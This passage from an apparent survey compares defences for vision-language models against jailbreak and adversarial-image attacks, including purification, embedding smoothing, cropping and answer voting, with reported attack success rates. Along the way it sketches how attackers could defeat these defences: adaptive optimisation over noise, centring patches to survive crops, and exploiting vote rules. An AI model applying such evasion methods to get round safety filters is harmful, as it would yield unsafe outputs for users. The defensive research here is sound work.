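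After step 3, the image still differs considerably from the clean one. For an attack with a budget of 32/255, the perturbation had a standard deviation of about 0.080. After 50 steps, the difference between the purified and clean images still had a standard deviation of about 0.053.

The distribution of the values changes more than their size. An optimised perturbation pushes many pixels to the limit of the budget, so its values cluster near +ε and −ε instead of around zero. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised values, is 3 for a Gaussian distribution. It was about 1.6 for this perturbation and between 2.9 and 3.2 after 50 steps, depending on the colour channel.

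Across attacks with budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, the residue after 50 steps had a standard deviation between about 0.03 and 0.10. Robust-VLGuard's training noise ranges from 0.01 to 0.15, so the training should help because it exposes the VLM to disturbances of about this size and shape.

A bell-shaped histogram does not prove that the residue is harmless, though, because an attack depends on where in the picture the values are, which kurtosis does not measure. An attacker could in principle arrange Gaussian-looking values into an effective pattern. Somewhat better evidence is that MiniGPT-4's image encoder places the purified image closer than the attacked image to a clean image with ordinary Gaussian noise.

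Without the training, purification only lowers the model's toxicity rate to about what it is with a noisy image. Attacks of the three strengths raised the rate on the original MiniGPT-4 to 53.6%, 59.4% and 67.2%. Purification with 50 steps lowered all three to about 45%, close to the 44.1% with plain noise and well above the clean rate of 34.8%. Using 100 steps lowered the rate for the weakest attack to 37.6% but left the other two above 42%.

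The supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* shows how purification and training combine, for a budget of 32/255 and 50 steps:

| Model | Safety training | Clean image | Attacked image | Attacked image, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | none | 50.5% | 65.0% | 53.1% |
| | VLGuard | 27.7% | 72.3% | 35.7% |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 57.7% | 66.0% | 58.5% |
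| | VLGuard | 50.3% | 70.4% | 51.1% |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | none | 34.8% | 59.4% | 45.5% |
| | VLGuard | 41.3% | 67.6% | 45.0% |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Purification mostly returns a model to its clean rate, and the safety training determines how low that rate is. After purification, LLaVA is within one point of its clean rate in all three versions, so its lower final rate with Robust-VLGuard comes from better behaviour on clean images. MiniGPT-4 is the clearest case for training on noise. Without safety training, its purified rate is 10.7 points above its clean rate, but with Robust-VLGuard it is slightly below. On InternVL2, ordinary VLGuard does nearly as well as Robust-VLGuard on toxicity but reduces helpfulness much more, as described above.

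Defending against stronger attacks takes more steps. At an attack strength of 64/255, the rates after 50 steps were 40.9% for the trained InternVL2 and 30.3% for the trained MiniGPT-4. After 100 steps, they fell to 35.7% and 10.6%. Wang and colleagues recommend 100 steps as a compromise between protection and time.

They acknowledge that resizing the image may introduce artefacts that the VLM never saw in training, and that real-world use will need better diffusion models. They also want to add noise during pre-training and extend the safety data to more tasks. Two further gaps seem more serious. They tested no attack that took the purification into account, and they measured helpfulness only for the trained models without purification, so we don't know how the full pipeline affects answers to ordinary questions.

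Fu and colleagues tested plain DiffPure on unattacked images, and their results suggest that it could greatly reduce accuracy when details matter. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.3% on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, and from 37.1% to 20.9% on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in the picture.

DiffCAP is designed to add no more noise than each image needs. It adds noise in small steps until two successive versions of the image have nearly the same CLIP embedding, then runs the diffusion model backwards. With DiffCAP, accuracy on TextVQA was 28.3% for clean images and 28.9% under an attack of 4/255 that reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero. It took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. DiffCAP was fairly robust to attackers who approximated the purification step, but that result does not apply to DiffPure-VLM, which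 uses a fixed number of steps.

### Noise on embeddings

The other option is to leave the pixels alone and add noise once the model has turned its input into embeddings. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, introduced such a defence for text-only models under the name RESTA, short for Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation. They compared several kinds of noise, of which two matter most here. Isotropic noise adds an independent random number to every coordinate of an embedding e:

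$$e' = e + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Directional noise draws a single random number and moves the embedding along its own direction:

$$e' = e + z\,\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert_2} = \left(1 + \frac{z}{\lVert e\rVert_2}\right) e, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

For example, the embedding (3, 4) has length 5. Directional noise with z = 1 turns it into (3.6, 4.8), which is longer but points the same way. Isotropic noise of (1, −1) turns it into (4, 3), which points in a different direction. Hase and colleagues reasoned that an embedding's direction may carry much of its meaning, so noise that preserves the direction should do less damage. Directional noise reliably preserves the direction only when σ is small compared with the embedding's length. If σ is half the length, about 2% of draws reverse the embedding.

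A given σ has a much stronger effect with isotropic noise than with directional noise. On Vicuna-13B, isotropic noise reduced the GCG attack from nearly full success to zero as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.04, while directional noise needed a range of 0.2 to 1.2. One reason is that isotropic noise accumulates over all the coordinates, so in a 5,000-dimensional embedding, σ = 0.04 produces noise with a total length of about 2.8.

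### Voting on the first tokens

RESTA does not have to group finished answers, because the copies vote on each token as the model writes:

1. Make k noisy versions of the user's embeddings. The system prompt stays as it is, because the attacker cannot change it.
2. Let the model choose the most likely next token for each version.
3. Take the most common choice and append it, without noise, to every version.
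4. Repeat this for the first 20 tokens, then write the rest of the answer from the original, noise-free input.

RESTA stops after 20 tokens because the opening of an answer usually determines the rest. Models tend to keep refusing after an apology and to comply after "Sure, here is". Stopping early also saves computation. With ten copies and a 500-token answer, RESTA needs 680 token predictions, whereas ten complete answers need 5,000. It also needs no judge model. SmoothGuard, a related defence that adds noise to images, clusters complete answers instead. After token 20, however, the model works from the attacker's unaltered input again, so RESTA relies on the opening to keep the rest of the answer safe.

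With ten copies and directional noise of σ = 1.0, RESTA cut the ASR on Vicuna-13B from 94% to 2% for GCG and from 84.1% to 30.4% for the more fluent PAIR attack. SmoothLLM cut it to 7% and 65.8%, respectively. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with reference answers, the win rate was 61.5% without a defence, 50.3% with RESTA and 27.8% with SmoothLLM. But on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions, RESTA lowered accuracy from 47% to 27.5%, close to SmoothLLM's 24%.

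The embedding noise appears to matter more than the voting. When Hase and colleagues kept the token vote but scrambled characters instead of embeddings, GCG still succeeded 44% of the time. In their summary table, however, they choose the kind of noise separately for different attacks and models, while a real defender has to choose before knowing the attack.

### RESTA on vision-language models

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models*, extended the defence to VLMs by adding noise to the joint sequence of image and text embeddings. Their algorithm votes on every token of the answer, not only the first 20, which gives up much of the saving in computation. They measured safety on JailBreakV-28K, a large collection of multimodal jailbreaks, and clean accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions. With directional noise, the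 results were:

| Model | σ (embedding scale) | ASR without → with RESTA | ScienceQA accuracy without → with RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.425 | 56.31% → 28.51% | 71.42% → 69.32% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.005 | 50.13% → 25.93% | 64.07% → 61.42% |

In both models, the attack success rate fell by about half and accuracy fell by two to three points. Isotropic noise gave a worse trade-off. The best σ was 85 times larger on Gemma than on LLaVA, so a defender has to tune it for each model.

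Some of the remaining attack successes may be false alarms from the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content. When Hase and colleagues tried the same model as a detector on text jailbreaks, it flagged 36 of the 54 cases that should have counted as safe. JailBreakV-28K also mixes many kinds of attack, so an average does not show how well RESTA works on optimised pixel perturbations.

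Directional noise may do little against some of those attacks. If an attacker has moved an image's embeddings to those of a different picture, changing their lengths leaves them pointing at the wrong picture. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino suggest that jailbreaks rely on fragile directions in embedding space, which is hard to reconcile with noise that preserves the direction of each embedding. But the noise does change the embeddings' lengths relative to one another, and an attack may depend on those relative lengths.

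All the tested attacks were also designed without RESTA in mind, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker with access to the model could easily simulate the noise by drawing random lengths while optimising the image and keeping only changes that work for most of them. Until someone tries this, the halved ASR has been shown only for attackers who do not know about the defence.

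## Cropping, compressing and other image transformations

Gaussian noise and random masking alter pixels independently of one another. Image operations such as compression, resizing and cropping make more structured changes, and they take so little compute that many image services already apply them by default. These operations can disable finely tuned perturbations, but the effect varies widely between attacks. Cropping can also remove an adversarial patch, but it can just as easily remove an object of the same size.

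### What each transformation removes

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Blurring and shrinking replace pixel values with averages of their neighbours. Rotation moves the pixels and interpolates new values between the old ones. Brightening by 10% multiplies every pixel value and the attacker's perturbation by 1.1, so the perturbation keeps its spatial pattern. Cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged until the model stretches the crop to its usual input size.

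From this one would expect roughly the following:

| Transformation | Removes | Should disturb | Should harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Fine detail within blocks | Fine-grained perturbations, some patches | Reading small print |
| Shrinking | Detail smaller than a new pixel | Fine-grained perturbations, small text | Small objects, small print, counting in crowded scenes |
| Blur | Sharp edges | Fine-grained perturbations, small text | Reading, counting small objects |
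| Rotation | Exact pixel positions, upright orientation | Fine-grained perturbations, patches | Reading, "left of" and "above" |
| Colour change | Exact colour values | Some fine-grained perturbations | Questions about colour, faint text |
| Random crop | Everything outside the crop | Patches and text near the edges | Counting, spatial relations, objects near the edges |

### Fine-grained perturbations

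*Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested two optimised jailbreak images on the open model Qwen-VL, using the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The table gives the ASR for an existing attack and for the paper's own:

| Transformation | Existing attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5% | 6% |
| Resizing to 90% | 7% | 10% |
| Blur, 3 × 3 pixels | 8% | 9% |
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | 67% | 91% |
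| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 5% | 19% |
| Colour change, +10% | 6% | 85% |
| Colour change, +20% | 5% | 25% |

Quality 90 is mild compression that most people would not notice, yet it stopped nearly all of these attacks.

The same transformations had far less effect on the perturbation in *PrivMark* (2026), a small, optimised change that an owner adds to a photograph so that VLMs do not reveal private details. *PrivMark* raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate from 2.8% to 72.7%. Resizing to 90%, which nearly eliminated the earlier perturbation, only lowered that rate to 71.2%. JPEG compression lowered it to 44.8% at quality 90 and to 23.7% at quality 50, which visibly degrades the picture. The models and goals differ, and neither paper explains the gap, so a transformation's success against one attack is a poor reason to trust it against another.

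Transformations can also restore some of the accuracy that an attack removes. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) measured accuracy on LLaVA-1.5 under projected gradient descent, a standard attack that adjusts an image step by step using the model's gradients. With a budget of 2/255, the attack lowered accuracy on VQAv2 from 86% to 45%. JPEG compression raised it to 68%, and random augmentation of the image raised it to 70%. On ImageNet-D, a test of object recognition in generated pictures, the attack lowered accuracy from 63% to 25%; compression raised it to 51% and augmentation to 55%. *PDA* does not report accuracy on unattacked images under either defence, so the effect of these defences on normal performance is unknown.

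These transformations do little against attacks that don't depend on fine detail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used a diffusion model to make image changes that were not limited to a small pixel budget, and tested them on OpenVLA and π0-FAST, two models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Even after JPEG compression at quality 10, the attack success rate was 90% on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST. The corresponding baselines on unattacked images were 23% and 14%.

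### Legible text

Like mild noise, mild transformations usually leave text legible. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) put attack prompts into images and measured the attack success rate. On a Mistral model, the rate was 74.5% for the original images, 73.5% after moderate blur and 26.7% after heavy blur. On Qwen3-VL, the rates were 43.4%, 38.3% and 25.2%, in the same order.

Rotation had a less predictable effect. Rotating the image by 30 degrees halved the ASR on Mistral to 37.7% and reduced it to 24.9% on Qwen3-VL, but left it at about 6% on GPT-4o. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026), which used black text on a white background and GPT-4o as judge, also found that rotation affected Mistral and Qwen3-VL much more than GPT-4o and Claude. Models that are good at reading rotated documents can presumably also read attack text in a rotated image.

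Shrinking an image should work against small text, since *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) found that embedded instructions become unreliable below a certain font size. But a user's receipt or road sign may contain text of the same size, and any transformation strong enough to make the attacker's words unreadable will make that text unreadable too.

### A patch under random crops

Cropping is the only transformation in the table that can remove a patch completely, and how often it does so depends on where the patch is. For example, a square patch that covers 5% of a square image is √0.05 ≈ 0.224 times as wide as the image. A randomly placed square crop that keeps half of the image's area is √0.5 ≈ 0.707 times as wide as the image, so its position can vary by 0.293 of the image's width both horizontally and vertically.

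If the patch's position is also random, the chance that it stays whole in the horizontal direction is

$$\frac{0.707 - 0.224}{1 - 0.224} \approx 0.62$$

The vertical direction is independent and has the same chance, so the patch survives whole in 0.62² ≈ 39% of crops. The same reasoning gives the other cases, including crops that keep only a quarter of the image:

| Patch position | Area kept | Whole | In part | Gone |
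|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | half | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | half | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Corner | half | 0% | 58% | 42% |
| Centre | quarter | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Random | quarter | 13% | 52% | 35% |
| Corner | quarter | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Half-area crops rarely remove the whole patch and never cut into one at the centre of the image, so an attacker who can choose the position would put it there. A patch that survives whole fills 10% of the cropped image, up from 5% of the original, although stretching the crop may disrupt the patch's pattern.

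An object the same size as the patch is equally likely to appear in a crop. If it could be anywhere in the image, a half-area crop contains all of it 39% of the time. The defender wants a crop that contains the object but not the patch. When the object is in the centre and the patch is in a corner, 42% of crops meet this condition. If they swap places, every crop contains the whole patch and none contains the whole object. If the patch is stuck onto the object, a crop can hardly remove one without the other.

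Taking a vote over many crops doesn't solve this. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, uses the fact that an attacker can influence only the views that contain altered pixels. If more than half of the crops overlap the patch, the attacker could in principle control the vote. Most crops would miss the patch in the centre only if they kept less than about 8% of the image, which would show very little of the scene.

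Some defences select which parts of an image to remove instead of removing them at random. *AMIA* (2025) masks the parts least related to the user's text and prompts the model to check whether the request is harmful. Together, these steps add 14% to inference time. The masking seems a sensible way to preserve the relevant object, but it would probably also preserve an adversarial patch placed on that object.

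### Letting cropped views correct the full image

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision*, use crops without relying on them for the final answer. Their defence, DPS, works as follows:

1. Make three partial views: a centre crop of half the image, a random crop of a quarter to a half, and an "adaptive" crop that a VLM selects.
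2. Have the VLM describe each view and answer the user's question from it, then summarise the three responses.
3. Give the VLM the full image, the question and the summaries, and ask for a final answer.

This takes about five model calls, half as many as SmoothVLM with ten copies. The method relies on the observation that a VLM usually keeps its answer about a clean image when given a wrong hint, but changes it easily when the image has been attacked. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a few examples. In one, a false hint about a bird made the model replace the attacker's horse with a bird in its answer, so the quality of the correction depends on what the crops show.

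They tested DPS on misleading images that had already fooled each model, with GPT-4o as judge. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) and, in the last column, the score on ordinary MM-Vet questions without and with DPS. The MM-Vet figures are for a version of DPS with an extra safety check.

| Model | ASR, SmoothVLM | ASR, DPS with one random crop | ASR, DPS | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
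| Qwen-VL-Plus | 91% | 48% | 31% | 57.3 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 51% | 39% | 69.3 → 66.8 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 88% | 60% | 39% | 68.8 → 67.8 |

SmoothVLM lowered the MM-Vet scores by 10 to 17 points. The loss under DPS was small on average but varied by model and skill. Qwen-VL-Plus lost 9.9 points on spatial questions and 6.0 on text reading, as one might expect from cropping. The other two models kept those skills but lost 4 to 7 points on questions that need outside knowledge.

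The attacks in this test suit DPS unusually well. Two of the three datasets use legible text, either a handwritten wrong label beside an object or a misleading sentence pasted above a photograph of a pet. According to the paper's appendix, the adaptive crop finds text boxes and keeps the rest of the picture, so it targets this kind of attack. The pasted sentence is also at the top, where a centre crop tends to leave it out. On the pet photographs, Qwen-VL-Plus had an ASR of 44% with one random crop, 33% with a centre crop and 31% with an adaptive one. Three random crops gave 47%, no better than one, although in a separate test on the same dataset the ASR fell from 55% to 25% as the number of crops rose from one to five.

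Against jailbreaks, DPS adds an instruction to avoid harmful topics, and this instruction accounts for most of the benefit. The instruction alone reduced the average ASR to 38% on Qwen-VL-Plus, 6% on GPT-4o-mini and 12% on Gemini. Adding the crops reduced it further, to 27%, 5% and 8%.

Zhou and colleagues report that DPS most often fails when the attack survives cropping. This is likely for a perturbation that covers the whole image, since every crop contains some of it and step 3 shows the model the full attacked image again. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tested such a case. The perturbation, with a base budget of 16/255, makes a model carry out a different task from the one in the user's question. The paper optimised it on the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 and also tried it on other open models. On MS-COCO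 photographs, the ASR was:

| Defence | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | BLIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Random resizing and padding | 13.7% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Small random rotation | 22.6% | 16.7% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| JPEG compression | 12.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| SmoothVLM | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DPS | 52.9% | 14.7% | 0% | 47.1% |

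SmoothVLM did best here and DPS was the weakest defence on two of the four models, the reverse of their ranking on misleading text. This makes sense because masking random pixels disrupts a fine pattern throughout the image, while a crop keeps much of it. A crop can cut off a large caption, though, which masking leaves readable. A defender who expects both kinds of attack can't choose between the two methods from either test alone.

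### Fixed and random transformations

If a defender always compresses images at the same quality, the compression is in effect one more layer of the model, and an attacker who knows about it can include it in the optimisation. The rounding step in JPEG has no useful gradient, but the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation. A transformation drawn afresh for each query is harder to deal with, because the attacker doesn't know which one the defender will use. The usual response is expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a perturbation δ that works on average:

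$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x+\delta),\,t)\big)\big]$$

Here T is the random transformation, and the loss 𝓛 is small when the answer is close to what the attacker wants. The average has only one term if the transformation is fixed, but if it is random, the attacker has to estimate the average from several transformed images at each step and find a δ that works for all of them.

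Optimising over random transformations gives the attacker some tolerance to random changes, but often not much. The cross-modal attack was optimised on the original image together with scaled, rotated, brightened, blurred and noisy versions. Random rotation still lowered its ASR from 100% to 22.6% on the model used for the optimisation. Its ASR was only modestly higher under rotation than under JPEG compression, which was not among the training transformations. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) added EOT to M-Attack and found no gain under JPEG, where the average ASR across four target models was 38% with and without it.

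Neither result shows that randomness is safe, since an attacker could use more samples or match the defender's transformations more closely. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, random augmentation did 2 to 4 points better than JPEG, but the paper describes adaptive attacks only on its own text-based defence, so it offers little evidence on whether randomness helps against such attacks.

Cropping differs from the other transformations because it can delete the attack. Guo and colleagues optimised their patch for driving scenes over random crops, using only crops that included the patch's centre. Such training can help a patch work when it is enlarged or partly cut off, but not when the crop excludes it entirely.

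## Combining many answers into one

However a defender alters the copies of an image, the model produces several answers, but the user needs one. The defender can't count free-text answers like CLIP's labels, because correct answers about the same photograph rarely use exactly the same words.

Counting votes by exact wording also favours the attacker. An attack optimised for one target text may produce nearly the same sentence on every copy where it works, while correct descriptions vary. If four of ten answers give the attacker's sentence and the other six describe the picture correctly, each in different words, the attacker's sentence wins with four votes because each correct description gets only one.

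The problem doesn't arise in tasks with few possible answers. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) compares multiple-choice answers by the option they select and ignores the reasoning around it. RESTA avoids the problem by voting on one token at a time. For ordinary free text, a defender can ask a judge model whether each answer is harmful, ask it which answers mean the same thing, or cluster numerical representations of the answers.

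### Voting on whether answers are harmful

In the simplest scheme that Seferis and colleagues propose, the VLM answers every noisy copy and a judge model marks each answer as harmful or harmless. They used Gemma 2 9B as the judge. The scheme outputs only the more common mark, so a chatbot built this way still needs a rule for what to show the user. If it picks a random answer from the majority, as SmoothLLM and SmoothVLM do, it should at least refuse when the majority is harmful.

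A defender who trusted the judge completely would not need a vote. They could return any answer the judge marked harmless and refuse if there were none. Even if each copy has only a 0.4 probability of defeating the attack, at least one of ten does so 99.4% of the time.

But this gives an imperfect judge ten chances to make a mistake. Suppose all ten answers are harmful and the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. A harmful answer then gets through 40% of the time. If the defender refuses unless at least five answers are marked harmless, the figure drops below 0.01%. The vote protects against occasional errors by the judge but not systematic ones, because a judge that misclassifies one answer will probably misclassify nine others that say almost the same thing.

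A harmless answer can be useless. Suppose heavy noise makes the model describe seven of ten copies as "a blurry picture" and the other three correctly. All ten answers are harmless, so the vote is unanimous, and choosing one at random gives the user a poor answer 70% of the time.

### When more copies help

The binomial formula from SmoothLLM shows how much a two-way vote can add. The table gives the chance that the vote defeats the attack, depending on the resistance of one copy, which is the probability that this copy alone defeats it:

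| Resistance of one copy | Ten copies, tie counts as defended | Ten copies, tie counts as attacked | 100 copies, tie counts as defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 99.99% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

Extra copies help at a resistance of 0.6 but do harm at 0.4, because voting amplifies the more likely outcome.

The tie rule matters most when the outcome is uncertain. At a resistance of 0.4 or 0.6, ten copies split five to five about 20% of the time, so the rule changes the result by about 20 percentage points. It also moves the break-even point, the resistance above which ten copies beat one, from about 0.42 when ties count as defended to about 0.58 when they count as attacked. With an odd number of copies, the break-even point is exactly 0.5.

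### Grouping answers that mean the same

A vote on harmfulness can't tell a correct description from a harmless but false one. For this, Seferis and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps a dictionary of answers and their votes:

1. Store the answer to the first noisy copy with one vote.
2. Ask the judge model whether the next answer means the same as one already in the dictionary.
3. If it does, add a vote to the stored answer. If not, store the new answer with one vote of its own.
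4. After the last copy, return the stored answer with the most votes, together with its count.

The user therefore gets one of the model's actual answers, the first that expressed the winning meaning, even though it may be the most clumsily worded of its group. In a tie, the pseudocode keeps whichever answer it checks first, so the order of the copies can decide the result. An answer can also win without a majority. If ten answers split three, two, two, two and one, the algorithm returns the answer with three votes, which the other seven copies contradicted, unless the defender sets a minimum count.

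*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a judge may split answers that mean the same or merge answers that differ. Splitting brings back the attacker's advantage. Six correct answers beat four copies of the attacker's text, but they lose if the judge divides them into groups of three, two and one. Merging can do more damage, because if the attacker's text is already in the dictionary, a correct answer merged with it becomes a vote for the attacker.

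For short factual questions, the same paper cites audits in which judge models grouped about 94% of answers correctly. The most common error was splitting long-winded refusals into separate groups. This could matter for a defence against jailbreaks, where a refusal is often the answer that should be chosen. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) instead looked at pairs of answers, and found that several automatic methods agreed with human groupings on roughly 80% to 90% of them. Both figures come from text-only questions. Descriptions of photographs are longer and mix several facts, so they are probably harder to group.

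Grouping answers by meaning is difficult partly because "means the same" has no fixed definition. A strict test requires each answer to imply the other, so it separates "a dog" from "a brown dog" because the first doesn't imply the second. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) therefore accepts an implication in one direction. But "a dog on a sofa" and "a cat on a sofa" both imply "an animal on a sofa", so if the vague answer comes first, this looser test could count dogs and cats as votes for the same thing. *Calibrated?* (2026), which groups answers to medical questions, acknowledges that several groupings can be valid, depending on the phrasing and the level of abstraction.

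How specific the comparison should be depends on what the user asked. "A dog" and "a golden retriever" are equivalent answers to "What animal is this?" but not to "What breed is this?", so the judge should see the question as well as the answers. If ten answers all differ, comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons. Seferis and colleagues used the harmful/harmless vote in their jailbreak experiments, so there is little evidence of how well the dictionary works on real descriptions.

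### SmoothGuard

Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, replace the judge with a clustering algorithm. Their defence works as follows:

1. Make nine copies of the image with Gaussian noise, by default at σ = 0.1, and keep the original as a tenth.
2. Have the VLM answer the user's question for all ten.
3. Turn each answer into an embedding with RoBERTa-base, a small language model.
4. Divide the embeddings into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until the clusters settle.
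5. Take the larger cluster and return the answer whose embedding points most nearly in the direction of its centre.

The user gets one of the model's own answers, chosen as typical of the larger cluster. Su and colleagues use two clusters because they often observed a large group of clean answers and a small group affected by the attack. They also mention a feedback loop and a vote based on sentiment, but define neither.

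The method always sorts the answers into two clusters, which is a strong assumption. If all ten answers agree, k-means still divides them, perhaps by length, and the method discards the smaller cluster, which does little harm. But if some answers are correct, some attacked and some vague, two of the three kinds have to share a cluster, and the typical answer of that cluster may be of either kind. The method has no stated rule for choosing between two clusters of five.

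RoBERTa-base may also group answers by the wrong features, because it was trained to fill in missing words, not to place sentences with the same meaning close together. "There is a stop sign" and "There is no stop sign" share nearly all their words, so they could well end up in the same cluster.

Including the unaltered copy keeps the defended answer close to the usual one on ordinary images, but it guarantees the attacker one vote if the attack works without noise. At least five of the nine noisy copies must then give clean answers to reach a tie. If each noisy copy has a 0.6 chance of resisting the attack, the defence succeeds 73% of the time even if ties count as successes, compared with 83% if all ten copies are noisy.

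Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, offer an alternative that makes no assumption about the number of clusters. Their method aims to return the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. In practice, it picks the output with the smallest median distance to the others. A few strange answers have little influence, however strange they are, because moving a point that is already outside the ball doesn't change the result. The full method also draws a second set of samples and abstains if it can't confirm that the ball holds about half of the outputs. This check needs many copies. With ten, at the paper's error rate, the method would always abstain, so a defender who can run only a few copies could use the selection rule but not the check.

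### What SmoothGuard achieved

Su and colleagues tested SmoothGuard on harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of text and image pairs. They replaced the images with a single adversarial image, optimised in advance for each model with a version of the VAE attack. LlamaGuard-7B decided whether an answer was unsafe. The table gives the average ASR over seven categories and the ASR in some of them:

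| Category | LLaVA-1.5-7B, no defence → SmoothGuard | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no defence → SmoothGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 41.4% → 23.5% | 3.5% → 1.8% |
| Illegal activity | 58.8% → 28.9% | 4.1% → 0% |
| Fraud | 51.3% → 16.9% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Malware | 34.1% → 27.3% | 9.1% → 6.8% |
| Sexual content | 54.1% → 45.9% | 5.5% → 4.6% |

On LLaVA, the average attack success rate fell by nearly half. It fell by two thirds for fraud but barely changed for malware and sexual content. The results for Qwen are weak evidence about the defence, because the attack rarely worked on that model even without it. The published rates are consistent with 22 successes in 833 requests without the defence and 10 with it.

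Some of the remaining 23.5% on LLaVA might also be requests that produce unsafe answers even with a harmless picture, and Wang and colleagues found that noise by itself can make such answers more likely. Without the rate of unsafe answers with a harmless picture, there is no way to tell how much of the attack's own effect SmoothGuard removed.

Su and colleagues also varied the noise from σ = 0.05 to 0.50 on a subset of the requests. The ASR was 58.8% without a defence, 30.9% at σ = 0.10 and about 26% at σ = 0.30. Increasing the noise further brought no consistent gain. The undefended rate matches LLaVA's rate for illegal activity, which suggests that the subset was the 97 requests in that category. If so, raising σ from 0.10 to 0.30 stopped only about five more attacks. The main experiment gave 28.9% for the same category at σ = 0.10, so repeating the test shifted the result by about two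 requests. Some noise clearly helps, but these results don't establish that 0.30 is better than 0.10.

SmoothGuard's experiments don't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the clustering. A single noisy copy might have done almost as well as ten, or a judge might have chosen better among the ten answers. The tests on ordinary questions have the same limitation, since they only compare the full procedure against no defence.

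### Why copies can fail together

The binomial formula assumes that the copies of an image succeed or fail independently, each with the same probability. This is reasonable for a fixed image and question because the defender draws new noise for each copy. But the probability differs between images because it depends on the scene, the perturbation and the model's weaknesses, which all copies of an image share.

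As with SmoothVLM's patches, an average hides this. Suppose copies resist the attack 60% of the time overall. If the resistance is 0.6 for every image, a majority vote over ten copies blocks the attack 83% of the time, counting ties as defended. If it is 0.9 for 62.5% of the images and 0.1 for the rest, the average is still 0.6, but the vote blocks the attack only about 63% of the time. A tester has to record the split of votes for each image, not only the final attack success rate, to find out which case applies.

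An attacker can also use EOT to make copies fail together. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) examined attacks on estimates of a model's confidence. In the settings it tested, smoothing appeared to work against an attack that ignored the noise, but not against one that accounted for it.

Answers depend on each other even more if the image doesn't change at all. Xu and colleagues tried self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and votes on the results. Every attempt used the same attacked image. Under the attack with a budget of 2/255 described earlier, voting raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy only from 45% to 49% on VQAv2 and from 25% to 32% on ImageNet-D.

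### Varying the question

PDA, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, also leaves the image unchanged but asks about it in different ways. The name stands for paraphrase, decompose and aggregate:

1. A language model, by default GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites the user's question in five ways without seeing the image.
2. It breaks each version into three simple questions about visible facts. For "Is this rice noodle soup?", these might ask whether there are thin noodles and whether there is broth.
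3. The VLM answers all 15 questions from the possibly attacked image.
4. The language model combines each set of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the five results gives the final answer.

The idea is that a perturbation may flip the answer to the original question without changing every visual detail that the model can report. A vote is possible in step 4 because the answers to VQAv2 and ImageNet-D are short. The results for an attack of 2/255 were:

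| Model and task | Clean accuracy, no defence → PDA | Accuracy under attack, no defence → PDA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2 | 86.2% → 87.1% | 44.5% → 75.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ImageNet-D | 62.5% → 75.8% | 24.8% → 57.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VQAv2 | 88.6% → 87.9% | 59.3% → 78.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, ImageNet-D | 64.6% → 79.8% | 32.0% → 56.6% |

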